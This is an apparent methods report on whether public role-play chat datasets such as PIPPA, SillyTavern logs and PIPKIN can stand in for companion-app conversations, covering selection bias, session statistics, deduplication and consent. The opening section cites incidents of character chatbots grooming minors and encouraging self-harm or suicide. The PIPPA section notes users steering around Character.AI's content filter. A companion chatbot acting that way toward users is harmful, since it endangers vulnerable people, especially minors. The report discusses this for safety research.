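# Public role-play chat logs as a proxy for companion-app conversations

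## Role-play chats, companion apps and the shortage of public logs

Companion apps are consumer chatbot services built for ongoing social, romantic or role-play conversation with a persona. Replika, from the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user one companion to customise. Users of Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, write characters and publish them for others to chat with. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) reports that Character.AI has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Much of the conversation there is role-play, in which the chatbot, and often the user, speaks as a character in a scenario.

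Companion-app companies publish almost none of their users' conversations, so researchers mostly use role-play that other people have made public: PIPPA, a collection of Character.AI chats that volunteers uploaded; chat logs and character files from SillyTavern, a free program that hobbyists install on their own computers; and the role-play in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Whether these chats resemble companion-app conversations depends on how they came about and who chose to share them.

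Safety researchers have the most pressing use for realistic companion conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, cite documented incidents in which character chatbots groomed minors, encouraged disordered eating or self-harm, and promoted suicide. The best-known lawsuit concerns a 14-year-old boy. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, recount that he spent much of his last weeks talking with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, add that the boy wrote as a character too, and that the fantasy continued into talk about deeply personal matters. A tester who types a plain statement of distress into an empty chat window reproduces very little of that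 context.

Harmless conversations can also be mistaken for harmful ones. Blake and colleagues note that Anthropic's classifiers, in an analysis of how people use its chatbot, often labelled *Dungeons & Dragons* role-play as harmful content. They suspect that some researchers studying companion harms have mistaken teasing for distress, and they worry more broadly that designers base safety measures on how adults imagine young people behave. Real logs would help reduce both kinds of error because they contain dangerous conversations as well as harmless ones that look dangerous.

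### How a character chat works

A creator begins by filling in a form. Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, according to Kieserman and colleagues. A tagline, a description and a longer definition are optional, and Lee and Joseph found that creators rarely fill in the definition, although it can run to 32,000 characters. On JanitorAI, another character-chat site, creators write a personality and an opening message and may add a scenario, according to JanitorAI's *The Basics*. The finished file or page is called a character card, and a full one holds a name, description, scenario, greeting and some sample dialogue.

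The language model keeps nothing of the character between replies, so the service has to send the card again each time the user writes. It assembles a single long text, the prompt, which the model continues. Hobbyists do the same with a front end such as SillyTavern, a program that handles characters and chat history and sends prompts to a model of the user's choice. SillyTavern's *Prompts* lists what goes into the text. A general instruction usually comes first; by default it asks for the character's next reply in a fictional chat with the user. The prompt also includes the character's description, anything the user has written about their own persona, background facts about the invented world, the earlier messages and the new one. Some users add a last instruction after all of this, which tends to influence the model more than the opening one.

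Companion apps do not usually show their prompts, but the outline seems to be similar. Character.AI's guide for creators, the *character book*, lists four influences on a reply: the character's attributes, user ratings from earlier conversations, the current user's persona, and the conversation so far. Card files have no counterpart to the ratings, so someone who copies a Character.AI persona into another program gets the character's text without any effect the ratings have had on the character.

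A prompt can hold only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to SillyTavern's *Character Design*, every request to the model includes the character's name, description, personality and scenario. Sample dialogue stays only until the chat history needs the room, and the greeting is included once, at the start. In the guide's example, a model that can take 2,048 tokens has room for about three exchanges of history if the card uses 1,000 of them. Later models have far more room. Characters in logs from early 2023 may therefore seem more forgetful than those in recent logs, regardless of what the user typed.

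The user then opens the chat and finds the greeting already there. Lee and Joseph describe it as a seed for both the model and the user. SillyTavern's guide recommends a long greeting to make very short replies less likely later, and JanitorAI tells creators that most models will follow the pattern of speech and action in the opening message. So before the user types anything, somebody else has set the place, the relationship and often the mood. The user did choose the card, which matters somewhat, but an analyst who treats the greeting as a sample of the user's own writing attributes it to the wrong person.

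Users can change either side of a role-play chat after it is written. SillyTavern's *Chatting* explains that a user who dislikes a reply can "swipe" to get a different one, rewrite it, delete it, or branch off from an earlier point into another version of the story. The program can even have the model write the user's next message. SillyTavern's developers advise users never to let an unwanted reply stand, because the model takes its style from the chat history. Character.AI users also swipe and delete replies. A stored chat is therefore more like an edited text than a recording, and unless the log keeps the rejected versions, a reader cannot tell whether the model behaved well on its own or the user kept correcting it.

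This report measures chats in messages and sessions. A message is one contribution by the user or the chatbot. A session is a single chat with one character, from its greeting to its last stored message, even if the user returns to it every evening for two months. A greeting, ten user messages and ten answers make a session of 21 messages. Many papers count "turns" instead, but some mean a single message and others mean a user's message together with its answer, so the same chat might have 21 turns in one paper and ten in another.

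### Three settings and who can see the logs

People have role-play conversations in three settings. In a companion app, the company supplies the model and hosts the persona, and the user needs only an account. With a hobbyist front end such as SillyTavern, the user supplies nearly everything. SillyTavern contains no language model, so the user connects it to a commercial service, a model on their own machine, or AI Horde, a cluster of volunteers' computers. Its developers say it has a steep learning curve, which suggests that the people who keep using it are those willing to put in the effort. The third setting is a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, that someone asks to play a part. These chats usually have no character card or greeting and open with the user's request.

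Companion-app operators hold the logs of conversations on their apps. According to Replika's *Privacy Policy*, the company keeps text messages for 24 months while an account is open. It uses automated systems to scan conversations for signs of serious harm, with human review "where necessary", and sends a reduced, de-identified portion to outside model providers to generate replies. Replika also tells users on a help page that people never read or answer messages on its behalf. This seems to conflict with the review clause, unless it only means that no employee poses as the chatbot. Tech.co's *Does Character AI Save Chats, and Is Character AI Safe?* reports that Character.AI saves chats and that its staff could in principle read them. According to the company's FAQ, as quoted in Stealth Optional's *Can Character AI creators see your chats?*, the people who wrote the characters cannot read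 the chats.

No company holds a full set of hobbyist chats. The user's copy of SillyTavern stores them as files, which the user can export. If the model runs on the same machine, nobody else has to see the chats. If it runs elsewhere, the host receives each prompt but may not keep it. Featherless, which hosts models for programs like SillyTavern, promises in *Privacy and Logging* not to log prompts or replies sent through its API. Hobbyist logs are the role-play conversations that enthusiasts chose to record and publish themselves, usually to help train open models.

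As with companion apps, the developers of general assistants hold the chat records. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* covers six American developers of leading models. All six appear to train on users' chats by default, and some keep the chats indefinitely. Researchers were able to release WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M because they had collected the logs on chat sites they ran themselves.

Companion companies seldom explain why they don't release even some of their chat logs, so we have to infer the reasons from their documents and circumstances. The most obvious is privacy. People tell a companion about their partners, health and sex lives, and deleting names does little to hide the identity of someone whose chats describe their job, street and divorce. Replika's policy also restricts anonymised messages to internal use and requires fresh consent before the company uses data for a materially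 different purpose, which would presumably include publication.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep their chat logs private. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic chatbot platforms, three Western and three Chinese, and concluded that the operators treat intimate histories as reusable assets. Nomi's terms let the company use what users write when financing or selling the service. Only three of the six platforms gave users any way to refuse the use of their chats for training. A firm that regards its logs as training material and as part of its sale value has little reason to give them to competitors. Lawsuits are also under way and the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several platforms, so my guess is that lawyers would advise against publication.

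Outsiders can see mostly the public pages of Character.AI's characters. Lee and Joseph collected these pages, including the characters' greetings, in very large numbers, as did Kieserman and colleagues. Kieserman and colleagues caution that the pages show how creators want a chatbot to behave, and that it may behave differently in conversation. Blake and colleagues read what users told one another on Character.AI's official Discord server. Zhang and colleagues obtained actual conversations by asking users, rather than the company, for chat histories. In this method, called data donation, users export their own chats and give them to researchers under a consent procedure. It provides conversations only from people willing to let a stranger read them.

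### What it means to use a proxy

A proxy is data used in place of data that researchers cannot get, on the assumption that the two agree in the respects that matter. Arguments about proxies should focus on which respects those are. PIPPA needs to match Character.AI only in the ways that matter for a given purpose. For a study of how people phrase a romantic scene, the age of the writers may matter a little and the average session length hardly at all, but both matter a great deal for setting a limit on teenagers' daily use.

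Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of being in a dataset is related to what one wants to measure. For example, if 100 of an app's 1,000 sessions contain violent scenes, and users are a bit prouder of those, they might publish 10% of them and 5% of the rest. The public dataset would then hold 10 violent sessions and 45 others, and a researcher would report that 18% of sessions are violent when the truth is 10%. Collecting a hundred times as many sessions in the same way would give 18% again and make the researcher more confident in it. A researcher who knew the two publication rates could correct the error by reweighting, but people who publish chats rarely leave a record of the ones they kept back.

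A coverage gap is worse because weighting can't correct it. The gap occurs when a group or kind of conversation had no chance of entering the dataset. For example, if an upload tool works only in a desktop browser, the dataset will contain no phone chats to weight. A researcher can use the desktop chats to represent the phone chats, but that assumes the two are alike. A collection that excludes minors has the same problem.

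Neither problem matters much when the goal is to find out what kinds of behaviour exist. One authentic log in which a character pleads with a user who is trying to leave is enough to show that this can happen, however unusual the uploader. A badly skewed sample can therefore still be useful for compiling test cases or finding ways in which a safety filter misreads fiction. Estimating how common the pleading is requires a sample whose relation to the whole is known, and a skewed collection can make the estimate too high or too low. The absence of a behaviour from the public logs is also weak evidence that it is rare, because it may be routine among people who never publish.

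Logs from another setting are an imperfect guide even to the kinds of behaviour that occur in companion apps. The chatbot's replies in a hobbyist log depend on the model and instructions the user chose, so a disturbing reply does not show that Replika's system would produce it. The users' messages are probably a better guide, since people bring similar wishes to different programs. But users also respond to the chatbot's replies, and someone talking to an unfiltered model may pursue topics that a companion app's filter would have blocked.

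Using public role-play logs to estimate how often something happens in companion apps can only be justified by comparing the logs with what is known about the apps. Four properties matter most: session length, intensity of use, user age and conversation content. Length is the easiest to compare, provided that every study counts in messages. Intensity means how often and how heavily a person uses the app and how much the relationship matters to them. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire adapted from one about Facebook, but a chat file that isn't linked to a user doesn't contain this information. Age is also hard to determine, because logs seldom include it and users may play characters much older or younger than themselves. Content can be read directly from the logs, but two studies that separate romance from sexual role-play differently will report different shares from identical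 chats.

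## PIPPA: Character.AI chats uploaded by Pygmalion users

PIPPA, short for Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI, is a public dataset of 25,940 Character.AI chats. Volunteers uploaded them to help train Pygmalion, a family of open role-play models that hobbyists were building. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes how the project collected the chats and what the files contain.

Collection began in December 2022, about three months after Character.AI opened to the public. A contributor known as 0x000011b wrote a userscript, a small program that runs in the browser, to copy a user's chats and the characters' descriptions from Character.AI. The user then sent them to the project's central server. Character.AI later changed its site and the script stopped working. Gosling and Dale give no closing date, but their paper came out in 2023, so every chat in PIPPA comes from the app's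 first year or so.

Contributors could give their chats to the project for training but keep them out of the public release. Gosling and Dale describe this as a chance to opt out, but they also write that the release contains only logs whose users "explicitly granted permission" for publication. The difference matters for anyone who overlooked the choice, because their chats would become public only under an opt-out. The paper doesn't include the number of people who declined, so outsiders can't estimate how much the public release leaves out. I expect the missing chats to be more intimate than the rest. Permission also came only from the person chatting, although somebody else often wrote the character, and Gosling and Dale don't mention asking the characters' creators.

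### Why the uploaders had gathered

Pygmalion AI's *Pygmalion Guide and FAQ*, dated December 2022 and last edited in July 2023, traces the project to users of 4chan's virtual YouTuber (/vt/) and technology (/g/) boards. These users came together after being "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services". The guide does not specify which services or what kind of freedom.

Character.AI's content filter is the most likely explanation. According to *CharacterAI*, an article in the fan-written encyclopedia Fanlore, the company added a filter against sexual replies shortly after launch. It didn't allow discussion of the filter on the official Reddit forum, so users set up two forums of their own. The founder of Chub AI, a site for uncensored character chats, told Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* that Character.AI's restrictions had prompted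 him to build it. Pygmalion's founders probably had the same complaint, but they don't say so in their guide.

Users had other reasons to look for alternatives to Character.AI. Fanlore lists virtual waiting rooms at busy times, characters that lost their personas, and a memory of about 20 messages. Gosling and Dale give a more practical reason for collecting the chats, which is that good dialogue for training role-play models was scarce.

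Users were still angry about filters after Character.AI's first year. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that dissatisfaction often followed what users saw as tighter limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play, especially on Character.AI and Replika. Pygmalion's users therefore had a common complaint, but they joined an effort to build a replacement, which most annoyed users presumably never do.

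Some contributors were probably already leaving Character.AI when they uploaded their chats. *Helpful Links*, an undated list of resources for Pygmalion users, includes a request to upload Character.AI logs "to help train Pygmalion", along with links to guides for importing a Character.AI character and continuing a Character.AI role-play with a Pygmalion model. A chat in PIPPA may therefore end where the user moved the story to another program. Contributing was easier than running a model at home; the project's guide recommends 16 GB of graphics memory for the mid-sized version. But a casual Character.AI user would have had little chance of hearing about the project.

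### What a record contains

Each record holds one session. Gosling and Dale print an example from a character called The Winter RPG, which runs a survival game in a frozen world. The record has eight fields:

- **Submission timestamp:** 1674795100921, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. It works out at 27 January 2023.
- **Categories:** labels that the character's creator chose, including "Games" and "Image Generating".
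- **Character identifier:** a string of letters and digits.
- **Name:** The Winter RPG.
- **Greeting:** the player is walking through snow with a backpack and a knife, hungry, and notices smoke from a camping site.
- **Definition:** the greeting again, followed by a sample exchange in which an imaginary user asks what is in the inventory.
- **Description:** the background to the game, in which a weapon from a world war has turned the planet into a desert of snow.
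- **Conversation:** the messages in order, each with a label for human or chatbot.

After the greeting, the user approaches the campfire in a five-word message, and the chatbot replies with a paragraph about three freezing strangers, the player's supplies and the storm. Gosling and Dale found that the chatbot's messages are generally longer than the users' across the dataset. They suspect that Character.AI trained its model on role-play with long messages. Users wrote about half of PIPPA's more than one million messages, but less than half of its text.

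A program that extracts users' writing should take it only from messages with the human label in the conversation field, because other text is easily mistaken for the user's. In the printed record, the greeting appears three times, and the definition contains a line that the creator made up in a user's voice. Gosling and Dale's formatting notes place sample exchanges in the description field, but their example places them in the definition field.

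PIPPA's records don't include replies that the user swiped away or that the filter blocked. Fanlore reports complaints that the filter cut kissing but allowed extreme violence, and describes users who steered scenes around the filter. A love scene in PIPPA that stalls or turns into a fight may therefore reflect the filter rather than what the user wanted.

The timestamp shows only when the chat reached the project's server. Gosling and Dale couldn't record when conversations took place because Character.AI's website didn't provide dates. The Winter RPG chat could have taken place between the app's launch in September 2022 and 27 January 2023. Someone who uploaded a hundred chats in one evening might have written them over several months. The messages have no times either, so an analyst can't tell whether a long chat took place in one night or over many short visits, or how often anyone used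 the app.

PIPPA's records also lack a user identifier, age and gender, and Gosling and Dale don't report how many people contributed. The dataset has an average of about 21 sessions for each of its 1,254 characters. Many people may have tried the same popular characters, or a few people may have repeatedly restarted their favourites, but the records don't show which. If a few heavy users wrote much of PIPPA, its 25,940 sessions provide far less independent evidence than the same number of sessions from different people would.

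Collecting chats from volunteers can preserve this information. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser extension that lets people contribute their chats with general-purpose models. It assigns each contributor a random identifier, dates every conversation, and offers an optional form for age, gender and country. The extension supported ChatGPT and two common chat interfaces, but no companion app. The later Character.AI chats that Zhang and colleagues obtained come from people who also answered a survey.

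### Short sessions and a few enormous ones

Gosling and Dale measure conversation length in "turns" without defining the term, but their totals show that a turn is one message. They count 1,049,015 items, which they call "dialogue sessions" in one place, though elsewhere they describe the dataset as having about a million messages. Divided among 25,940 conversations, that is 40.44 items each, almost exactly the mean of 40.41 turns they report. If a turn were a pair of messages, the mean would be about 20.

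The median session has 10 messages, including the greeting, and the user wrote four or five of them. The mean is four times the median because a minority of sessions are very long. The standard deviation is 145 messages, and the longest session has 11,491.

The published figures imply that messages are spread very unevenly across sessions. The shorter half of the sessions have at most 10 messages each, so together they hold at most about 130,000 messages, or 12% of the total. The longest session contains about 1% of the messages in PIPPA. It also accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in session length, and without it the standard deviation would fall from 145 to about 126.

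Results therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher samples sessions or messages. Half of all sessions have 10 messages or fewer, but a message picked at random comes from a session that is, on average, about 560 messages long (the mean squared length divided by the mean length, or (145² + 40.41²) / 40.41). If a researcher runs a classifier over every message and reports the share that are romantic, the result will mostly reflect a small number of very long role-plays. Giving each session equal weight would make it mostly reflect chats that barely got started.

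Gosling and Dale attribute the spread to differences between users, some of whom chat briefly and others at great length. That may be right, but the public records aren't enough to confirm it. One person could drop twenty characters after a few lines each, then stay with another for weeks. It would then be a mistake to read the short sessions as light use, because they would come from a heavy user looking for a good character.

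Some sessions are also shorter than the stories they belong to. Fanlore reports that characters became less coherent as a chat grew. If the model could remember only about 20 messages, it was working from less than 0.2% of the 11,491-message session by the end. Users may have started again with the same character, splitting one long relationship over several sessions. Uploads also captured only the beginning of any chat still in progress, and nobody can identify these cases without dates.

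### Duplicates, checking and redaction

PIPPA also exists in a deduplicated version. *Dataset Card for "PIPPA_TavernFormat"* documents a conversion of that version for Tavern front ends such as SillyTavern, and lists 11,841 conversations. If the conversion lost none, deduplication removed 14,099 sessions, or 54% of the original. Neither this card nor the paper gives the rule for identifying duplicates.

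Repeated uploads are the obvious source of duplicates. A user who ran the script in January and again in March would have sent the January chats twice. But deleting identical records could also remove real sessions. If two people open the same character, read the greeting and leave, their logs match word for word, and deleting one would make the typical session look longer than it was. A looser rule might instead delete the January copy of a chat that had grown by March, which would be better for most purposes.

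The median of 10 and the mean of 40.41 describe the full version, in which more than half of the records may be repeats, so the figures need to be recalculated for the smaller version. The converted files also omit the timestamp and the character identifier. Without the identifier, characters with the same name are hard to tell apart, and Fanlore mentions complaints about the many copies of the same character by different creators.

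Nobody checked all of the logs. Gosling and Dale warn that quality varies and that some material may be unsuitable. The contributors were anonymous, so the project couldn't easily tell whether someone had edited a chat before sending it. I doubt many people did this, and broken files and test chats are probably more common problems.

The project also searched the public files for personal information and removed or altered what it found, though Gosling and Dale concede that some may remain. This protects contributors, but details may be missing or changed in the passages most useful for studying companionship, such as those where a user tells a character where they live or who has just left them. In role-play, a full name and home town may also belong to a character the user invented.

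### Anime, fantasy and action

Creators on Character.AI could give a character several category labels or none. The most common labels among PIPPA's characters are "Anime", "Fantasy" and "Action", and a few labels account for a large share of the total. Gosling and Dale attribute this to the Pygmalion community, which included many anime fans and liked fantasy and action role-play. They knew the community as insiders but present no survey of it. Their explanation is also consistent with the project's origin on a board about virtual YouTubers, who usually appear as anime-style characters.

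However, part of the skew may come from Character.AI users in general. According to Fanlore, anime characters, especially anime girls, were favourites on both the official and unofficial Character.AI forums on Reddit in spring 2023. But people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are enthusiasts too, so their tastes may not be typical. Measuring how far PIPPA departs from ordinary use would require the categories of all Character.AI chats from the same months, which only the company could supply.

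The label counts are also a poor guide to what people talked about. They count characters, so an anime character with two sessions adds as much to the total as one with two thousand. Every record in the original files includes its character's categories, so an analyst could recount by session or by message. Even then, "Anime" describes the character and may have little to do with the conversation, since a user can tell an anime character about a bad day at school.

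### PIPPA as evidence about users

People have mostly used PIPPA for its original purpose, to train models. *Model Details*, the model card of a later Pygmalion model, lists PIPPA as part of a training set of hundreds of millions of tokens. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of research on role-playing language models, includes PIPPA in a table of datasets for depicting characters and labels its method "Dialogue Synthesis", the survey's term for conversations that a language model generates. That label leaves out the half of the messages that people wrote. Don-Yehiya and colleagues brought together public collections of human conversations with chatbots, including WildChat but not PIPPA. A non-exhaustive search found no studies that use PIPPA as evidence about users.

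The neglect is a little surprising, because PIPPA has strengths as evidence. The people in it were using an actual companion app, with that app's characters, model and filter. Earlier role-play datasets that Gosling and Dale discuss were further from this. LIGHT consists of dialogues that crowdworkers produced for a fantasy text adventure, and FIREBALL consists of *Dungeons & Dragons* games on Discord. PIPPA's contributors also submitted their chats after the fact. They did not know before December 2022 that the project would ask for their chats, so they had no reason to perform for researchers in anything they wrote before then. This is less certain for later chats, and the lack of dates makes it impossible to separate the two groups.

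PIPPA holds a small fraction of Character.AI's chats, but its origin matters more than its size. *The Memo* (2022), an AI newsletter, quoted Character.AI's announcement that its test version was generating a billion words a day. The deduplicated PIPPA files come to about 175 million bytes, or very roughly 30 million words, including the character descriptions. At the announced rate, Character.AI produced that much text in about three quarters of an hour. PIPPA also covers a small share of the characters. It has 1,254, while Lee and Joseph later collected 2.1 million English greetings from around a million creators. A random sample of PIPPA's size would still be ample for most questions, but PIPPA's sessions come from people who had found one particular project, installed its script and agreed to publication.

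The chatbot's messages have aged the most. Gosling and Dale don't identify the model Character.AI used in early 2023, but the company has almost certainly replaced it since. The users' messages should have aged better, but they can also reflect the old model's limits, such as when a user keeps reminding the chatbot of its own name.

The app's user base has probably changed as well. Kieserman and colleagues found in 2026 that intimate role-play with young, masculine-presenting characters was prominent on Character.AI, whereas Fanlore describes anime girls as forum favourites in 2023. The first source covers public character pages and the second the tastes of Reddit users, but method alone would not easily explain so large a difference. Character.AI has also barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters since 25 November 2025, according to Blake and colleagues. Some of PIPPA's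 contributors may have been under 18, but the files don't identify which chats were theirs.

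## SillyTavern logs and character cards

PIPPA had one upload tool, one server and a paper explaining both. Other hobbyist logs are published less systematically. Someone saves a chat on their own computer, and an edited version later appears on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Character cards are much easier to find than chats, but they show what creators intended rather than what users did.

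### What SillyTavern saves

SillyTavern keeps each chat as a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. The first line holds the user's name, the character's name and the creation date. Each later line holds one message's text, the speaker's name, the date and time, and a marker showing whether the message came from the user's side. PIPPA lacks these message dates.

Dates in SillyTavern logs can be wrong. SillyTavern can import chats from other programs, and at least one release stamps every imported message with the time of the import, so a chat that lasted two months appears to have happened all at once. The program adds the word "imported" to the file's name, but renaming the file or merging it with others removes that label.

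The format doesn't prove where a chat took place either. SillyTavern's *Chat File Management* recommends importing Character.AI chats with the same script that was used to collect PIPPA. The Chrome Web Store extension *JanitorAI Chat Downloader, Reader & Exporter* saves JanitorAI chats in SillyTavern's format. Some "SillyTavern logs" may therefore be conversations from hosted character sites. Those logs would be better evidence about companion apps if researchers could identify them.

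When a user edits a message, the saved file contains the new wording. Luker's *Chat Management*, a guide to a program apparently derived from SillyTavern, warns that editing a message does not regenerate the replies after it. If a user changes "I hate you" to "I missed you" but keeps the character's wounded answer, the log shows a character that responds to affection with hurt, although the model was answering "I hate you".

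Other tools also affect the logs. Users can move messages up or down, or hide them from the model while leaving them in the chat, according to SillyTavern. The "Continue" button extends the last reply, so two separately generated pieces of text look like one message. An optional extension automatically replaces text that matches a pattern. If a user splits a story at message 80 and continues both versions to message 100, the two chats contain 200 messages in total, but only 120 distinct ones.

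The original chat file can still contain discarded replies. Luker's *variable op log* explains that SillyTavern stores data for each alternative version of a reply. An analyst with that file could see how often a user asked for another answer, which would be a useful sign of dissatisfaction.

SillyTavern can export a chat as an unchanged copy of the JSONL file or as plain text with only the speakers' names and their messages. The text version leaves out the dates, the alternative replies and the hidden messages. If an extension has supplied different text for display, such as a translation, the text version contains that instead of the original. Neither export includes the character card, which SillyTavern stores separately, whereas PIPPA's records include the persona.

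### How a chat becomes training data

Hobbyists who compile training data look for good writing and discard the rest. One Hugging Face dataset documents this process unusually well. Its compiler scraped role-play from several fan communities on Discord, a group chat service. People wrote both sides of these conversations, but the cleaning steps would change a chatbot log in the same ways.

The compiler first split the conversations by day, assuming that most long role-plays begin and end within a single day. A story that lasted a week could become seven conversations. In most versions of the dataset, the compiler also joined consecutive messages from the same author, which lowers the message count without removing any text. Conversations from Discord threads all have the placeholder date 4 July 1776, so nobody can work out when they took place.

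The compiler then removed links, emotes and out-of-character remarks. This makes sense for a model that is supposed to stay in character, but it makes the logs less useful for research on companionship, because out-of-character remarks are where people mention that they are tired, upset or late for work.

Length filters had the largest effect. The dataset began with about 14,000 conversations. Requiring at least three messages, and a mean and median of at least 80 tokens per message (about 60 words), left about 10,000. Raising the minimum to six messages left about 5,000, and raising the token threshold to 125 left about 4,000. The strictest version contains no conversations in which people mostly exchanged one-line messages.

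A six-message minimum would also distort a dataset like PIPPA, where half of the sessions have 10 messages or fewer, by removing many of the abandoned chats and raising the median. The average length in a filtered dataset depends partly on the compiler's threshold, so it is of little use without the filtering rules.

One version of the Discord dataset includes character descriptions, scenarios and genre tags that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, added after the conversations took place. These additions resemble character cards, but nobody used them to start a conversation.

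People who compile datasets may also merge logs with unrelated material. One published mixture, with conversations of 3 to 145 messages, includes both collaborative story chats and a request to explain Maxwell's equations. The identifiers give some idea of each conversation's source, but someone who sampled the mixture without checking them could mistake homework help for role-play.

### Public logs and their origins

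The Discord dataset is a poor substitute for companion-app chats, however well its compiler documented the cleaning, because it contains no chatbot behaviour. A human partner can take a day to answer, refuse a plot or leave for good, and the writer can't swipe away a partner's reply to get another, as a chatbot user can. The writers also had another person's feelings to consider. The dataset may still help researchers study how people write scenes together.

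Consent is also doubtful. The compiler describes scraping the servers but does not mention asking the writers for permission. One file replaces their usernames with random ones, but other files in the same dataset keep the real usernames, so the replacement does not conceal them. The licence allows non-commercial use, but it sets only the compiler's terms for reuse and is not evidence that the writers consented.

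*PIPKIN 60K Creative* is a closer successor to PIPPA, which inspired it. The 2026 dataset has 63,000 examples and more than 500 million tokens, and is available under the permissive MIT licence. People get free use of open models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5, in exchange for anonymous data. This attracts a different group from PIPPA's volunteers, since people may join for the free models without caring about the dataset.

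The average example has about 8,300 tokens of input and a reply of 592 tokens, or roughly 440 words. The input almost certainly includes the instructions, the character card and earlier messages as well as the user's latest one, which makes it more complete than an exported SillyTavern chat. The 8,300 tokens can't be converted into a number of messages, because the card could take up a large or small share of them.

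The 63,000 examples probably come from fewer than 63,000 sessions. Each example has one input and one reply on average, since 63,000 times about 8,900 tokens gives 560 million, in line with the stated total. A front end resends the earlier messages with every request, so one session with 50 user messages could produce 50 examples, each a little longer than the last. The description calls the conversations "unique", but that may only mean that no two examples are identical.

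In another log on Hugging Face, which covers ten days in March 2026 and several of the same models, a story set at an Antarctic research station appears twice, two and a half minutes apart. Counting repeated records as separate sessions would give long role-plays far too much weight, as sampling by message does in PIPPA. An analyst should first group the records that share a beginning and keep only the longest in each group. The replies in this log also name a different model from the one requested, so it is unclear which model wrote them.

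Lucidity AI, which publishes the PIPKIN series, also lists a version with 28,200 rows and one with 118,000. If the larger versions include the smaller ones, adding the datasets together would count the same chats two or three times.

New Eden's *Roleplay-Logs-V2* is at the other extreme. In early 2025 it consisted of one 17.7-megabyte file with between 1,000 and 10,000 records, no description and no licence. Those figures imply an average of about 300 to 3,000 words per record. Its title suggests that it contains chats between people and a model, but outsiders could not check who wrote them, which program the writers used or whether they had agreed to publication. A developer might still train a model on such a file, but it has almost no value as evidence about users.

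### What a character card contains

Hobbyist cards and Character.AI's character forms have similar parts but divide them differently. The table uses the field list in SillyTavern's *Characters* and the one Kieserman and colleagues recorded from Character.AI in 2025. Character.AI's limits are in characters of text.

| Purpose | SillyTavern | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Name | Name (20) |
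| Opening | First message and optional alternatives | Greeting (4,096) |
| Persona | Description, personality, scenario | Description (500) |
| Detailed guidance | Example messages, replacement instructions | Definition (32,000) |
| Help for people browsing | Creator's notes, version, tags | Tagline (50), up to five tags |

Replacement instructions let a card's creator override the general instruction that opens the prompt, or the final one that follows the chat history. Character.AI has no separate field for them. Two users with the same model and settings may get very different behaviour because one card carries its own rules, and a log without the card would not show why.

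Kieserman and colleagues tested which of Character.AI's fields affect the model. They made 40 copies of one character and wrote that it was 21 years old in the tagline, description, greeting or definition. When they asked each copy its age, 39 answered correctly and one refused. Even the tagline, which exists to help people find a character, evidently reaches the model. They then made 50 copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and some copies gave an age that appeared nowhere on the card.

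A card may not show how a particular chat began. SillyTavern users can choose between alternative greetings, and Character.AI added multiple greetings in July 2025. Character.AI also has a setting in which the model replaces the creator's greeting with a new variation at the start of each chat.

After the greeting, creators have little control over the conversation. Some warn in the greeting that they can't control what the character will do. Kieserman and colleagues found Reddit users who complained that characters turned flirtatious during family role-play, or proposed marriage after one compliment. Complaints that filters had stopped a romantic or sexual scene were far more common. In all of these cases, someone who read only the card would get the wrong idea of the conversation.

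### Two surveys of Character.AI's characters

Kieserman and colleagues began their survey in April 2025 with Character.AI's site map, a list of characters that the company had selected. They collected pages for 784,137 of those characters, then visited the creators' pages to find other public characters those creators had made. By August they had 5,761,412 character descriptions from 337,863 creators.

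They analysed 2,468 of these in detail, all in English. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample and 1,468 were popular characters that ranked in the top 1,000 by interactions or by upvotes. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts to learn what users wanted. For part of this work they searched for posts about "addiction", so the posts can describe that experience but can't show how common it is.

The two main uses were intimate role-play and what the researchers call narrative exploration. Intimate role-play often involved a dominant male character, such as a possessive boyfriend, a boss or a mafia leader. In narrative exploration, users built stories in fictional worlds, invented or borrowed from games, anime and books. Many characters served both purposes. Reddit users described finishing stories they had once abandoned, getting past writer's block and putting a television character through therapy.

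| Cards that included | Random sample | Most popular |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 51% | 63% |
| A power imbalance | 16% | 26% |
| Violence or abuse | 12% | 22% |
| Jealous or obsessive attachment | 9% | 18% |
| A character from an existing fandom | 57% | 39% |
| A school setting | 14% | 20% |
| Organised crime | 3% | 8% |

"Intimate" is a broad label that covers spouses, secret crushes, and cards that only hint at romance by calling a character "charming" or "flirty", so the 63% is not an estimate of how many popular characters are sexual. "Violence" is also broad and includes yelling and characters who would kill to protect the user.

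Lee and Joseph conducted the other survey between July 2024 and January 2025. They started with creators featured on Character.AI's front page, then moved on to the accounts those creators followed. They reached about 1.27 million users and 3.02 million characters, but analysed only the English greetings longer than 50 letters.

Their results are broadly similar despite the different approach. Relationship drama with male characters and shy school romances were among the most popular themes. Two annotators who read samples of greetings judged the user to be less powerful than the other characters in 43% of cases and more powerful in 17%. They saw the user as more feminine in 33% and less feminine in 10%. Other characters offered therapy or let users rehearse coming out as transgender.

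Lee and Joseph found that between a quarter and a half of greetings involved an existing fandom, depending on how strictly they matched the names. The 57% in the other study's random sample is slightly above that range, which isn't surprising because that study used every field of the card instead of only the name and greeting.

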